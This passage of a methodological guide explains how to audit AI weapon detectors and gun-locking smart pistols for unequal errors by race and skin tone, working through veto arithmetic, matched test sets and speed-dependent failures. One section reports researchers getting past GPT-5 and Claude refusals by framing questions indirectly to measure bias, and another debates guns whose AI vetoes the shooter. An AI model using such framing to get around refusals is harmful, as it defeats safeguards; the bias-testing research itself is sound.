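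Equal error rates also suit this task because a gun is a visible object. If a detector's output depends only on the object, and the object is equally clear in every group's images, its false alarm and miss rates will be the same for all groups that carry the same things. A gap therefore suggests that something about the person or the image is affecting the result. COMPAS, by contrast, uses facts about a defendant's life to predict something that has not happened yet.

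Long rejects this standard. He argues that people who pose an equal risk should receive equal treatment, and that equal false alarm rates often prevent this. Suppose two people from different groups hold similar dark objects, and such an object is 50 times as likely to be seen when someone has a gun as when they don't. If 2 percent of the first person's group are armed, the odds of a gun are 50 × 2 to 98, a probability of 51 percent. If 1 percent of the second person's group are armed, the odds are 50 × 1 to 99, or 34 percent. A school that sends police whenever a gun is more likely than not would send them only to the first person. To treat the two alike, it must ignore information about their groups that would reduce its errors overall.

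A system can also have unequal false alarm rates without being faulty. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) constructs an example in which a given score means the same probability in two groups, whose base rates are 50 and 30 percent. With one cutoff for everyone, the false alarm rates are 26.7 and 9.3 percent. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that harmless people in one group may look riskier than harmless people in another. If a school's drill team carries wooden rifles and draws mostly from one group, any even-handed detector will raise more false alarms for that group. Making the detector less sensitive for that group would leave its members less protected from real guns.

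The drill team is a good reason to compare groups on the same objects before blaming the software, and to treat a gap as grounds for investigation rather than proof of unfairness. Long's argument is harder to answer. A school that ignores base rates will probably make somewhat more errors. But it would most likely estimate those rates from records of where police and teachers have searched, which may reflect past bias. Using base rates also improves accuracy less as the pictures get clearer, because clear evidence about the object outweighs a small difference in base rates.

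Corbett-Davies and Goel's case for a single risk cutoff assumes, as they acknowledge, that errors harm everyone equally. In their example, preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm, so a court should detain anyone with at least a 50 percent chance of committing a crime. If detention did 1.5 times as much harm to members of one group, that group's cutoff would be 75 percent. If armed police are more likely to injure members of one group after a false alarm, the same reasoning supports requiring more evidence before sending police after them.

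### What a veto does to the errors

With a veto system, the weapon fires only if the person and the system both judge the target to be a threat, so:

share of harmless people shot = person's false alarm rate × share of wrongful shots that the system allows

share of real threats shot = person's hit rate × share of justified shots that the system allows

As long as the person decides as before, a veto can only reduce false alarms and increase misses. Students in the second study of the 2002 shooting task shot 12.0 percent of unarmed White men and 16.5 percent of unarmed Black men. The table shows how a veto would change those rates.

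| | White targets | Black targets | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | 12.0% | 16.5% | 4.5 points | 1.4 |
| Veto stops 80% of wrongful shots at both | 2.4% | 3.3% | 0.9 points | 1.4 |
| Veto stops 80% at White targets, 70% at Black targets | 2.4% | 4.95% | 2.55 points | 2.1 |

A veto that works equally well for both groups leaves the ratio between their rates unchanged, because it multiplies both rates by 0.2. With the unequal veto, unarmed Black men are twice as likely as unarmed White men to be shot, even though both groups are much safer than without it. A vendor could truthfully advertise that this veto nearly halves the racial gap, while a critic could truthfully say that it worsens the disparity, because the difference between the rates shrinks but their ratio grows. The auditor should therefore report all four rates. To bring the rate for Black targets down to 2.4 percent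 as well, the veto would have to stop 85.5 percent of the wrongful shots at them.

An officer may also become more willing to fire if he expects the pistol to block his mistaken shots. If the pistol's veto stops 70 percent of wrongful shots, his false alarm rate for Black targets would have to rise from 16.5 to 55 percent to cancel the benefit, but a smaller rise would still reduce it.

The weak point in the calculation is the 80 percent figure, because a developer will probably measure it on harmless people in general, whereas the veto has to work on those whom people mistake for threats. Consider 1,000 unarmed men, of whom players would shoot 165. A system that wrongly classifies 200 of the 1,000 as threats is right 80 percent of the time. If its errors are independent of the players' errors, it will stop about 132 of the 165 shots. If 130 of its errors fall on the men whom players would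 shoot, it will stop only 35, or 21 percent.

This kind of overlap is plausible because some cases are hard for both people and software. Players mistook a stripe on a man's shorts for a gun, and software could easily make the same mistake. It could also easily err when the scene is dark or a hand hides most of a phone. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites an experiment in which 27 independently developed versions of a program failed together much more often than expected by chance.

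Amoei and colleagues propose a way to measure how much doctors' errors overlap with those of language models, and it would work for weapons too. The doctor records a decision without help, the model judges the same case from the same information, and the auditor counts how often both are wrong. In their worked example, the doctor errs in 9.5 percent of cases and the model in 7.5 percent. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71 percent of cases (0.095 × 0.075), but both are wrong in 1.5 percent, about twice as many. To audit a system that can veto a shot, the auditor would put officers in a simulator, collect the cases in which they wrongly fire, and measure what share the system stops in each group.

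The system should also reach its judgment without knowing the officer's. In a medical trial that Amoei and colleagues describe, a language model gave all of a doctor's diagnoses in 48 percent of 58 sampled cases when it answered second, but in 3 percent when it answered first. A veto system that receives the dispatcher's false report of a gun may likewise repeat the officer's mistake. Investigators might then treat the system's agreement as independent support for the shooting. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this error, in which people count the same evidence twice because it reaches them by two routes.

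A wrongful veto can get an officer killed, and the officer may lose a second or two working out why the pistol didn't fire. Even a low rate of wrongful vetoes matters, because most people whom police shoot are armed. Suppose officers decide to fire 1,000 times and are right 950 times. A system that blocks 80 percent of wrongful shots and 5 percent of justified ones would block 40 wrongful shots and about 48 justified ones. If officers were right only 900 times, it would block 80 wrongful shots and 45 justified ones. We can't tell whether such a system would save lives without knowing how often officers are wrong when they decide to fire, and how often a blocked shot ends in a death.

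### Guns that refuse to fire

Bringsjord and colleagues designed their gun-locking AI to stop mass shooters. It applies the doctrine of double effect, a principle about acts that do both good and harm. Roughly, a shot is permissible if it does enough good on balance and the shooter intends only the good, does not use the harm as a means to it, and would rather not have had to fire. In their simulation of an attack, the gun locks because the program proves that the killing is forbidden and cannot prove that the doctrine excuses it.

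Bringsjord has also suggested that the technology could stop police from shooting people who pose no threat, according to ExpertFile's *Could Smarter Guns Be the Key To Stopping Mass Shootings* (2021). But an officer who mistakes a wallet for a gun intends to save a life, so a test of his intentions will not stop him. The shot fails the doctrine only because it does no good, and the system can detect this only if it identifies the object as a wallet. For honest mistakes, the ethical reasoning therefore adds little to ordinary gun detection, which would have to work from a moving pistol in a fraction of a second. ExpertFile reports that the simulated system took 2.3 seconds, about twice as long as the Spokane officers needed to shoot.

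The critics concentrate on wrongful vetoes. Bearing Arms' *Researchers Want To Equip Smart Guns With "Ethical AI"* (2021), from a gun-rights outlet, raises the cases of a bystander who draws a pistol to stop a shooter and a user who sees a threat that the gun's camera misses. It also describes an abused partner who grabs a gun and points it at the abuser. A camera would show one armed person and one unarmed person, but not what happened earlier. These examples suggest that an auditor of a veto system needs to define groups for the people holding the gun as well as the people it is pointed at. Wrongful vetoes might affect women defending themselves at home, or plainclothes officers, more often than officers in uniform.

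The Next Web's *Researchers propose ‘ethically correct AI’ for smart guns* (2021) accepts that the system could cause unnecessary deaths, but compares these with roughly 24,000 gun suicides and 14,000 gun murders a year in the United States. That comparison assumes the system would be in most guns. Bearing Arms points out that Americans already own about 400 million guns without it. Bringsjord and colleagues reply that AI outside the weapon, such as a network of city sensors, could detect an attacker on his way and stop him. Huffman (2021), in *Quote of the day*, responds that if this worked, the gun would not need its own AI. He has a point about mass shooters, but city sensors would not stop an officer who arrives and mistakes a wallet for a gun.

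The designers also have to decide what the gun does when it lacks information. *Smarter guns for dumber gun control* (Fioretti, 2019) assumes that it would have to lock, since otherwise a killer could disable the safeguard by wrapping the gun in foil. That choice makes sense for a rifle in a shopper's car. But a police pistol that locks by default would wrongly veto a justified shot whenever a lens was blocked or the calculation was too slow, while one that fires by default would allow any mistaken shot that the system could not assess in time. The auditor should record the pistol's default and count every case in which the system gives no answer as the error that default produces.

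## Second step: build test cases that differ only in the person

If a gun detector responds only to the object, changing the person who holds it should not change the output. To check this with a matched test, the auditor shows the detector people with different skin tones holding the same phone in the same pose and hallway, and counts how often each version sets off an alert.

Some companies imply that their software needs no such test because it ignores race. A brochure from ZeroEyes, which sells gun detection software, promises "No Profiling or Bias" and says the software doesn't detect skin color or clothing style. AlgorithmWatch's *Unchecked use of computer vision by police carries high risks of discrimination* includes a similar argument from BriefCam, whose video software police use in several European cities. BriefCam said its software could not discriminate because it didn't use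 skin tone as a variable. It also said its training data was balanced but declined to give details, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of the article.

A detector's output can depend on skin color even if nobody gave it a label for race, because it receives the color of every pixel, including those that show skin around the object.

### How unequal errors arise without race as an input

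Contrast is the simplest cause. A black phone has a sharp outline against a pale palm and a faint one against a dark palm, and the reverse is true of a silver phone. The error a faint outline will cause is hard to predict, because the hand and phone might merge into a gun-like shape, or a real gun might blend into the hand.

Lighting can make this worse, because a camera usually sets one exposure for the whole scene. A dark-skinned student in front of a bright window may appear as little more than a silhouette. *FRTE Demographics*, from the face recognition tests run by the US standards agency NIST, mentions underexposure of dark-skinned people and overexposure of fair-skinned people as sources of error.

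Error rates can also differ between groups when the pictures are good. NIST notes that a face recognition algorithm's scores for one group can be shifted relative to another's, possibly because the training images included too few people from that group. In a gun detector, a similar shift would move one group's bell curve for harmless cases closer to the alert threshold.

Footage of real shootings is scarce, so companies train gun detectors on staged or synthetic images. According to *Draw a Gun, Trigger an Algorithm*, Omnilert used video game simulations, action movies and thousands of hours of video of employees holding toy or real guns. Another company, Arcarithm, photographed guns in front of a green screen and pasted them into scenes such as offices. If few of the people in such footage have dark skin, the detector has few examples of dark-skinned hands to learn from.

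A detector may also learn to associate guns with clothing or places. If the gunmen in its training films mostly wear hooded sweatshirts, it can learn to treat a hood as evidence of a gun. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traced some stereotypes in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to a large dataset that developers use to train such models. The people who label training images can add their own assumptions. AlgorithmWatch reports that they often earn a few cents per task, which encourages them to work fast and give clients what they expect.

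### The thermometer that became a gun

In April 2020, AlgorithmWatch reported that Google Vision, an image-labeling service, had labeled a thermometer in a dark-skinned person's hand "gun". It labeled a similar picture of a light-skinned person "electronic device". Because the pictures were different, something other than skin could have changed the label. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* describes a better comparison, in which the same dark-skinned hand with a light overlay produced the label "tool".

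The overlay result made it much more likely that the hand's color mattered, but it could not show why. Lightening the hand also changes its contrast with the thermometer, so the error might have come from a faint outline or from a learned association between dark skin and guns. And testing one thermometer cannot show how often the error happens.

Google apologized and said that the service had mislabeled some objects as firearms "across a range of skin tones" (quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *AlgorithmWatch identifies racial bias in Google Vision Cloud algorithm; Google apologises*, 2020). That could be true even if the error was much more common with dark skin.

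Google then restricted the "gun" label to cases where the software was highly certain. This raises the cutoff for everyone without removing the cause of the bias. Suppose harmless objects in dark hands score half a standard deviation closer to "gun" than those in light hands, giving false alarm rates of 15.9 and 6.7 percent. Raising the cutoff by one standard deviation lowers the rates to 2.3 and 0.6 percent. Both groups face fewer false alarms, but the ratio between their rates rises from 2.4 to 3.7. If real guns score on average three standard deviations above harmless objects in light hands, the share of real guns missed also rises from 7 to 31 percent.

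### Why ordinary photographs can mislead

An auditor could collect ordinary photographs instead of staging them and compare error rates by skin tone, as researchers have done with software that detects people. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, found worse performance on darker-skinned pedestrians in driving footage, and neither the time of day nor objects blocking the view explained the difference. *FACET* (2023), which introduced a large set of labeled photographs, also reports the lowest detection rates for the darkest skin tones.

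But Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, reversed the result. They ran a newer type of detector on the *FACET* photographs and at first found the same advantage for light skin. When they kept only photographs in which everyone had the same skin tone label, the detector did better on darker-skinned people by most measures. They then used a driving simulator to compare figures in similar clothes. Skin tone made little difference, but the detector consistently did worse on children. The simulator had only one figure per skin tone, so this is weak evidence that the detector treats skin tones equally. The results do suggest that who else is in a photograph, or what people wear, can create or hide a gap.

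In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) took four collections of real photographs that researchers use to test for gender bias and trained a program to guess a person's gender from a list of the objects in the picture. It was right 71 to 81 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. A model that reacts to tennis rackets or kitchen pans could therefore appear to react to gender.

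Next, they hid some objects or blurred the background, and recalculated each model's bias score. For models that answer questions about pictures, the score was the difference between how often they answered "yes" for men and for women to questions such as "Is this person selfish?" Hiding 10 percent of the objects changed one model's score by an average of 20 percent. A slight blur changed some scores by more than 150 percent. On one collection, the model that had seemed least biased became the second most biased after the researchers hid objects.

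They recommend publishing a measure of sensitivity alongside the bias score:

sensitivity = 100 × |original score − score after the change| ÷ |original score|

This is good advice, but the paper's example is odd. In it, a model with a bias score of 0.05 and a sensitivity of 10 percent counts as more reliably unbiased than one with a score of 0.03 and a sensitivity of 50 percent. Changes of that size would put the first score between 0.045 and 0.055 and the second between 0.015 and 0.045, so the second model would never score worse than the first. An auditor should simply publish each group's error rates before and after the change. If blurring the hallway removes most of the gap between two groups, the hallway probably caused much of it.

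### Building the matched set

For a school camera, the auditor could proceed as follows.

1. Take the harmless objects from the operator's own record of false alarms. Add others that people or software have mistaken for guns, such as phones, wallets, tools and bags of chips, and include dark and light versions of each. Use replica guns in a closed building to measure misses.
2. Recruit at least 20 people for each skin tone group, with a similar mix of heights, builds and ages. Give them the same clothes and a picture of the grip to copy.
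3. Film every person with every object, in every scene and under every kind of lighting, using the cameras that the school will use.
4. Repeat part of the set with hooded sweatshirts, long coats and gloves on the same people, so that clothing gets its own comparison.
5. Write down the rule for discarding a bad picture before running the detector.

Toy guns need a separate count, because Omnilert's training video included toys and its software may flag them by design.

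With 20 people per group, 10 objects, 5 scenes and 3 kinds of lighting, the auditor gets 3,000 pictures of each group, but they show only 20 different people. Suppose each person sets off 2 false alarms in 150 pictures, except for one dark-skinned man whose bulky watch sets off 60. His group's false alarm rate is 98 ÷ 3,000, or 3.3 percent, compared with 40 ÷ 3,000, or 1.3 percent, for the other group. Without him, both rates are 1.3 percent.

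The auditor should therefore recalculate the gap leaving out each person in turn, then each object and each scene. The report should still include the man with the watch, since people wear watches, but his results are evidence about the effect of watches. A stripe on one man's shorts caused a similar problem in the 2002 shooting task.

Using both dark and light objects also helps separate the effect of contrast from that of learned association. The table gives invented false alarm rates for a black phone and a silver one. On a lightness scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white), the black phone is 20, the silver phone is 75, the dark hand is 35 and the light hand is 70.

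| | Black phone, dark / light hand | Silver phone, dark / light hand |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in lightness between phone and hand | 15 / 50 | 40 / 5 |
| False alarms if low contrast is the cause | 3% / 1% | 1% / 3% |
| False alarms if the detector associates dark skin with guns | 3% / 1% | 3% / 1% |

A test with only black phones would give the same result for both causes. With both phones, low contrast produces an average of 2 percent for each group, which looks fair. But if most students at the school carry black phones, dark-skinned students will still set off more false alarms. The auditor should report the results for each object separately and also weight the objects by how common they are at the school.

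### Photographs, edits and generated images

An auditor can make matched cases in three ways.

| Method | Advantage | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Staged photographs | Real cameras, hands and light | The people differ in more than skin tone |
| Edited photographs | Pose, object and scene stay identical | Editing leaves traces, and recolored skin may not reflect light realistically |
| Generated images | Cheap to make in large numbers | The generator may alter the object or add stereotypes of its own |

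Staged photographs should count most because they are closest to what the camera will capture. The people in them also differ in ways such as hand size or posture, but these differences tend to average out as the number of people grows.

Edited photographs are best for investigating a cause. To check that the detector isn't reacting to traces of editing, the auditor can make two copies of a photograph showing a light hand, darkening the hand in both and then restoring its original color in one. If the detector gives different results for the restored copy and the untouched photograph, the editing itself is affecting the detector.

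Generated images take a lot of work to match. For *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024) used the image generator Midjourney to create a picture of a person in an everyday scene, then asked for variations until they had a Black man, a Black woman, a White man and a White woman in nearly the same picture. They checked every set by eye and accepted small differences that would not affect how a person interpreted the scene. They ended up with 200 images of 50 scenes. They acknowledge that a model might still react to differences people don't notice.

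Artificial test images can also make a gun detector look better than it is. If its developer trained it on simulations or pasted-in guns, the test images may resemble its training data more than real footage does. Generated images are useful for finding weak spots quickly, but the auditor should then confirm each weak spot with real people and objects.

### Recording skin tone

Race only roughly indicates what a camera records. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition systems based on older methods show high levels of bias* describes a study of three face detectors in which skin tone predicted failures better than self-reported race. Even so, skin tone may not cause a racial gap. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) cites conflicting results, including a study in which Black men had a higher false match rate than White men among those under 40, but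 a lower rate among older men.

Researchers often ask people to match skin in a photograph to a scale. The older Fitzpatrick scale comes from dermatology and describes how skin responds to ultraviolet light. The Monk scale has ten tones and covers dark skin in more detail. Ratings on both scales depend on the photograph's lighting, because dim light makes anyone look darker, so *FACET* lets its labelers give a range of tones.

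Software can calculate skin tone instead. The usual measure, the individual typology angle, uses lightness (L*) and a value for how yellow or blue the skin is (b*):

angle = arctan[(L* − 50) ÷ b*]

*TrustSkin* (Cabanas, Pedro and Mery, 2025) classes skin with an angle above 55 degrees as light, 30 to 55 as medium and below 30 as dark. Suppose a volunteer's skin has an L* of 65 and a b* of 18 in a well-lit room. The angle is arctan((65 − 50) ÷ 18), or 40 degrees, which is medium. In a dim corridor, L* might fall to 55 while b* stays the same. The angle would then be arctan((55 − 50) ÷ 18), or 16 degrees, and the same person would be classed as dark.

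Cabanas and colleagues propose using lightness together with hue, which distinguishes reddish from yellowish skin. They found that this grouped people more consistently than the angle did. But their method still uses lightness, and its special rule for brown tones may need adjusting for other pictures. Only 52 of the 2,864 faces in their test set fell into the dark group, an average of six or seven for each of the eight emotions the software had to recognize. That is too few to show whether the new grouping reveals real differences in error rates.

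An auditor who stages the pictures can avoid most of this difficulty by measuring each volunteer's skin under the same lamp, next to a card of known colors, and using that measurement to assign the volunteer to a group. The auditor should also record the lightness of the hand and the object in every test picture to help explain the detector's failures.

### What tests of vision-language models found

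Vision-language models, such as GPT-5, can answer written questions about pictures. An operator could use one to review a gun detector's alerts. Researchers have tested many of these models for social bias, but mostly by asking about a person's character or job.

Fraser and Kiritchenko tested four early models on their matched images. For ten ambiguous scenes, they asked the models whether the person was doing something criminal or innocent, such as burgling a house or opening a window at home. None of the models' answers differed significantly by race, but a test with only ten scenes could have missed a moderate bias.

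The results were less reassuring when the researchers asked the models for descriptions and stories. One model, mPLUG-Owl, described nonexistent guns in pictures of Black people with a baseball bat or a ski mask, while another portrayed only the White man in a ski mask as a criminal. These are examples rather than error rates, but reporting a nonexistent gun is the kind of mistake that matters here. An auditor should test a model with the same wording that the operator will use, since a model that passes on one question may fail on another.

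Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025), in *Ask Me Again Differently*, tested the effect of wording on a larger scale. For their benchmark, GRAS, they combined 5,010 photographs with 100 character traits and asked about each trait in five ways, such as "Is the person in the image [trait]?" and "Does the person look [trait]?" The wording significantly changed the answers. They scored bias by counting the traits for which a model's answers differed significantly between groups, then averaging the counts for gender, race, age and skin tone. Five models scored between 98 and 100 out of 100.

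These scores sound worse than they are. A trait counts as biased if any of the five wordings gives a p-value of 0.05 or less, so an unbiased model would score between 5 and 23 by chance, depending on how closely its answers to the five wordings agree. With thousands of photographs, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The score therefore shows that differences are common but does not measure their size. The photographs also show different people in different settings, so some of the differences may come from expressions or backgrounds.

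In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) used more uniform pictures of 597 people, all with neutral expressions and the same gray T-shirt. They tested versions of CLIP trained on either 400 million or 2 billion captioned pictures. For each face, every model chose the best of eight labels, including "human being", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The table shows how often three models chose "criminal" for men, with results for the smaller training set first.

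| Model | Black men | Latino men | White men | Black–White gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-14 (large) | 12% → 77% | 2% → 71% | 8% → 61% | 4 → 16 points |
| ViT-B-16 (small) | 89% → 49% | 84% → 38% | 63% → 27% | 26 → 23 points |
| ViT-B-32 (small) | 99% → 80% | 98% → 51% | 89% → 33% | 10 → 46 points |

The study's best-known result is in the first row, where more training data made the large model far more likely to label Black and Latino men as criminals. But the rate for White men also rose, by 53 points, so most of the change came from the model choosing "criminal" more often for men of any group. The Black–White gap grew most in one of the small models, even though that model used the label less often after training on more data. An auditor who looked only at the rate for Black men would think the small model had become fairer.

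Birhane and colleagues warn that other labels or wording could easily reverse their results. The choice they gave the models was also artificial, since seven of the eight labels were insulting. The study still shows that an update can change error rates drastically, and by different amounts for different groups. An auditor should therefore rerun the matched set whenever the vendor changes the model.

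Newer models often refuse such questions. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 gave no usable answer to 52 percent of the questions they sampled from Fraser and Kiritchenko's test, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave none to 81 percent. They therefore attached a photograph as if it showed the user and asked for something unrelated, such as a story about an imaginary person. No model refused, and all 20 gave different kinds of answers depending on who was in the photograph, for example by writing about mechanics for men and nurses for women.

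On a scale from 0 to 100, the gender difference in the stories was 14.5 for GPT-5 and 48.0 for the worst model, InternVL3.5-14B. The racial differences ranged from 16.8 for GPT-5 to 27.8. Even an unbiased model would score above zero because the stories vary randomly, so comparisons between models are more informative than the scores themselves. GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are no longer their makers' latest models, and newer ones may behave differently.

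This method avoids refusals by not asking about the person in the picture, but a gun detector's reviewer has to be asked about that person. As with the pistol, the auditor should score a refusal by what the system does when it gets no answer, and should also check whether refusals are more common for some groups.

### Tests of commercial gun detectors

No published test appears to give a commercial gun detector's false alarm and miss rates by skin tone. Hundreds of school buildings may use some kind of AI weapons detection, though data is limited, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026).

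The closest thing to such a test comes from a vendor, ZeroEyes (2021), which summarized a study of 29,817 images that had set off false alarms at 11 sites, including schools and shopping malls. The images contained 278,695 people, and the software had mistaken 183 of them for guns. The company concluded that skin tone made no significant difference.

The summary doesn't support that conclusion. It gives no figures for any skin tone. It also seems to count only cases in which the software mistook part of a person for a gun, which would leave out cases in which it mistook a phone or thermometer in someone's hand for one. And like any log that records only alerts, it leaves out the people who walked past without causing one.

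ZeroEyes also wrongly reports that 0.0656 percent of the false positives were people. It divided 183 by the total number of people in the images. Dividing by the number of false alarm images gives about 0.6 percent, nine times as much.

Buyers can run their own tests. EUSD's *Omnilert Gun Detection Test Performed 08/31/2022* (2022) describes how a school district had officers display weapons in front of its cameras, starting at six in the morning to compare low light with daylight. One parking lot camera detected nothing, even when an officer held up a pistol well within the advertised range. The district was checking light and distance, but the same exercise could have been a small matched test if volunteers of different skin tones had carried phones as well as replica guns.

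## Third step: test at operating speed

A detector can pass a matched test and still make unequal errors at a school if it had more time to decide in the test than it has at the school. In the shooting task, a tighter deadline shifted racial bias from players' speed to their errors. Software doesn't feel time pressure as people do, but it also has to meet a deadline, and its developers can only save time by having it use less evidence or do less calculation.

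| Way of saving time | What the system loses | Why one group might lose more |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer video frames | Later and clearer views of the object | The camera exposes some hands badly, so one frame shows little |
| Lower resolution | Fine detail | A faint outline between hand and phone disappears first |
| Smaller or compressed network | Capacity to store unusual cases | The training images include few people from that group |
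| Early exit | The network's later layers | Its pictures leave the network on weaker evidence |
| Cap on written reasoning | Steps that a language model would have written | Cases that contradict a stereotype may take more steps |

An early exit lets a network answer before it has run all its layers. *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks* (2025) explains that developers attach extra classifiers at several depths, and the calculation stops at the first one whose confidence is high enough. This threshold resembles the distance between the boundaries in the drift diffusion model, since lowering it gives faster answers based on less evidence. *Hierarchical adaptive control for real-time dynamic inference at the edge* (2026) describes a method that lowers the threshold whenever the system exceeds its time limit. If a school's cameras shared one processor and used this method, the software could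 base its answers on the least evidence when the corridors were full.

Time limits don't affect a network that always runs the same calculation the way they affect people. If the network needs 150 milliseconds to classify a picture, giving it two seconds won't change the result. People are also rushed only some of the time, but when a company shrinks a network to fit inside a camera, the effect is like rushing every judgment it makes from then on. And people seem to need time to control a stereotype, while a network's later layers won't correct one unless they were trained to.

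### Running the test

1. Install the software on the hardware that the operator will use, with the same settings. A vendor's demonstration may run a larger network on a faster computer.
2. Choose several time limits, including the real one. For a pistol that must decide in a quarter of a second, these might be 100 milliseconds, 250 milliseconds, half a second and two seconds.
3. Run every matched test case at every limit, and repeat the real limit while the system is busy with other cameras. Use the alert threshold that the operator will use.
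4. For each case, log the answer, the confidence score, the decision time, and the exit or network that produced the answer.
5. Plot each group's false alarm rate and miss rate against the time limit.

In this invented example, a detector takes ten frames a second and averages their scores. It raises an alert when the average exceeds 1. Harmless objects score 0 on average and guns score 2, whoever is holding them. Single-frame scores have a standard deviation of 1.0 for group A and 1.2 for group B, whose hands the camera exposes badly. If the noise in each frame is independent, averaging *n* frames divides the standard deviation by √*n*. The alert threshold is therefore √*n* standard deviations above the average harmless score for group A, and √*n* ÷ 1.2 for group B.

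At 200 milliseconds the detector has two frames, so the threshold for group B is 1.41 ÷ 1.2, or 1.18 standard deviations above the average. About 11.9 percent of a normal curve lies beyond that point. The miss rates equal the false alarm rates because the threshold is halfway between the two averages.

| Time limit | Frames | Error rate, group A | Error rate, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 2 | 7.9% | 11.9% |
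| 500 ms | 5 | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| 1 second | 10 | 0.08% | 0.42% |
| 2 seconds | 20 | 0.00% | 0.01% |

With 3,000 harmless clips per group, an auditor who tested only at two seconds would probably see no false alarms and conclude that the groups were equal. At 200 milliseconds, he would see about 236 false alarms for group A and 358 for group B. Between 200 milliseconds and one second, the gap between the groups' false-alarm rates shrinks from 4 percentage points to a third of a point, while the ratio of the rates grows from 1.5 to about 5.

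Neighboring frames of real video look alike, so the noise would average out more slowly. If a shadow stayed on the hand throughout, or the detector had learned to associate dark skin with guns, extra frames would hardly help and the gap would persist at two seconds. The shape of the curves can therefore help identify the cause.

Confidence scores can reveal a problem that error rates don't show. At two seconds, 1.3 percent of group A's harmless clips and 3.1 percent of group B's still score above 0.5, halfway to an alert. Neither group has a measurable error rate, but group B has less margin if the lighting gets worse.

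Timeouts need the same care. Suppose another detector is tested on 1,000 real guns held by members of each group. For group A, it raises 900 alerts, classifies 80 guns as harmless and runs out of time on 20. For group B, the figures are 800, 70 and 130. If the auditor drops the timeouts, the miss rates are 80 ÷ 980 and 70 ÷ 870, or about 8 percent for both groups. But a detector that runs out of time raises no alert, so the true miss rates are 10 percent for group A and 20 percent for group B.

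### Early exits and backup networks

Chiu, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Multi-Exit Framework for Facial Attribute Classification*, compared answers from different depths of the same network. They trained ordinary image networks on photographs of faces, then attached classifiers at several depths. With one network on celebrity photographs, the final layer was 6 percent more accurate than the shallowest classifier, but its score for unequal errors between groups was more than six times as high. This is the opposite of what we would expect from human haste, which would make the early answers less equal.

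A good fairness score doesn't make early exits safe. A poor classifier can look fair because it is equally bad for everyone, as a coin toss would be. The paper's formula for unequal errors, as printed, can also hide a gap because it adds the difference in hit rates to the difference in false alarm rates before taking the absolute value. If a detector's hit rate were 10 percentage points lower for one group and its false alarm rate 10 points higher, the two differences would cancel and the score would be zero.

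*Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025) points out that developers usually set the exit threshold on a small sample of data and assume it will suit later data. If that sample included few people from one group, developers wouldn't know whether high-confidence judgments were as reliable for that group as for others.

A similar design runs a small network on every picture and uses a large one only when the small one is unsure. *EcoFair* (Anoosha, Thakker and colleagues, 2026) tested this on photographs of skin lesions, using three pairs of networks and three image collections, and measured the share of cancers caught in each demographic group. The gap between groups was wider with the combined system than with the small network alone in seven of the nine tests, and narrower than with the large network alone in six. On average, the large network had a slightly bigger gap than the small one, so extra computation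 did not reliably narrow the gap. In some tests the worst-served group's rate moved by 10 or 20 percentage points, which suggests that some groups contained very few cancers.

A gun detector built this way would take longest on the pictures it sends to the large network. If it sent pictures of one group there more often, a strict deadline would cause more timeouts for that group, and therefore more missed guns.

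### Compressed networks

Companies shrink networks in three main ways. Pruning sets many of the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) to zero, quantization stores each weight with less precision, and distillation trains a small network to imitate a large one.

Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, pruned 95 percent of the weights of a network that classified celebrities as blond or not blond. Accuracy fell only from 94.7 to 93.4 percent. But the false alarm rate, the share of non-blond people classified as blond, rose by 50 percent for men and 6 percent for women. They link this to the training pictures, less than 1 percent of which showed blond men, and conclude that compression amplifies existing bias.

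Those percentages are relative to very different starting points. Men's false alarm rate rose from 0.93 to about 1.4 percent and women's from 4.1 to about 4.4 percent, so the gap narrowed slightly. The gap in miss rates also narrowed, but the gap in total errors grew from 4.8 to about 6 points. More worryingly, the false alarm rate for older men doubled to about 2.3 percent while overall accuracy barely changed.

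Better pruning may avoid much of the harm. In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) trained for longer on the same celebrity photographs and chose which weights to remove across the whole network instead of layer by layer. They removed 90 to 95 percent of the weights without a significant increase in bias, which they measured mainly by whether the network exaggerated associations in the data. Beyond 95 percent, bias grew for some attributes even though the pruned networks were still more accurate than the original. More outputs also fell in the uncertain middle range, which is another reason to log confidence.

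In studies of other systems, compression increased bias in some cases and reduced it in others. In speech recognition, *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) reports that pruning half the weights more than doubled a performance gap between Black and Asian speakers, while quantizing a model of the same size had much smaller effects. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) cites one study in which heavy pruning sharply widened the gap between women and men, and another in which a different kind of pruning reduced bias. For language models, *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) found that one quantization method raised stereotyped preferences by about 6 points for men and lowered them by about 4 for women, while the overall change was close to zero.

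None of these studies tested weapon detection, and an auditor can't use them to predict which group a compressed gun detector will fail. The auditor should run the original and compressed versions on the same matched cases and examine every picture on which they disagree. Hooker and colleagues used a similar method to compare 30 compressed networks with 30 originals, and the originals were right about only half of the disputed pictures. Comparing the two versions finds hard cases without labeling people by group. The auditor still needs the error rates for each group, because both versions may make the same mistake.

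### Reasoning before answering

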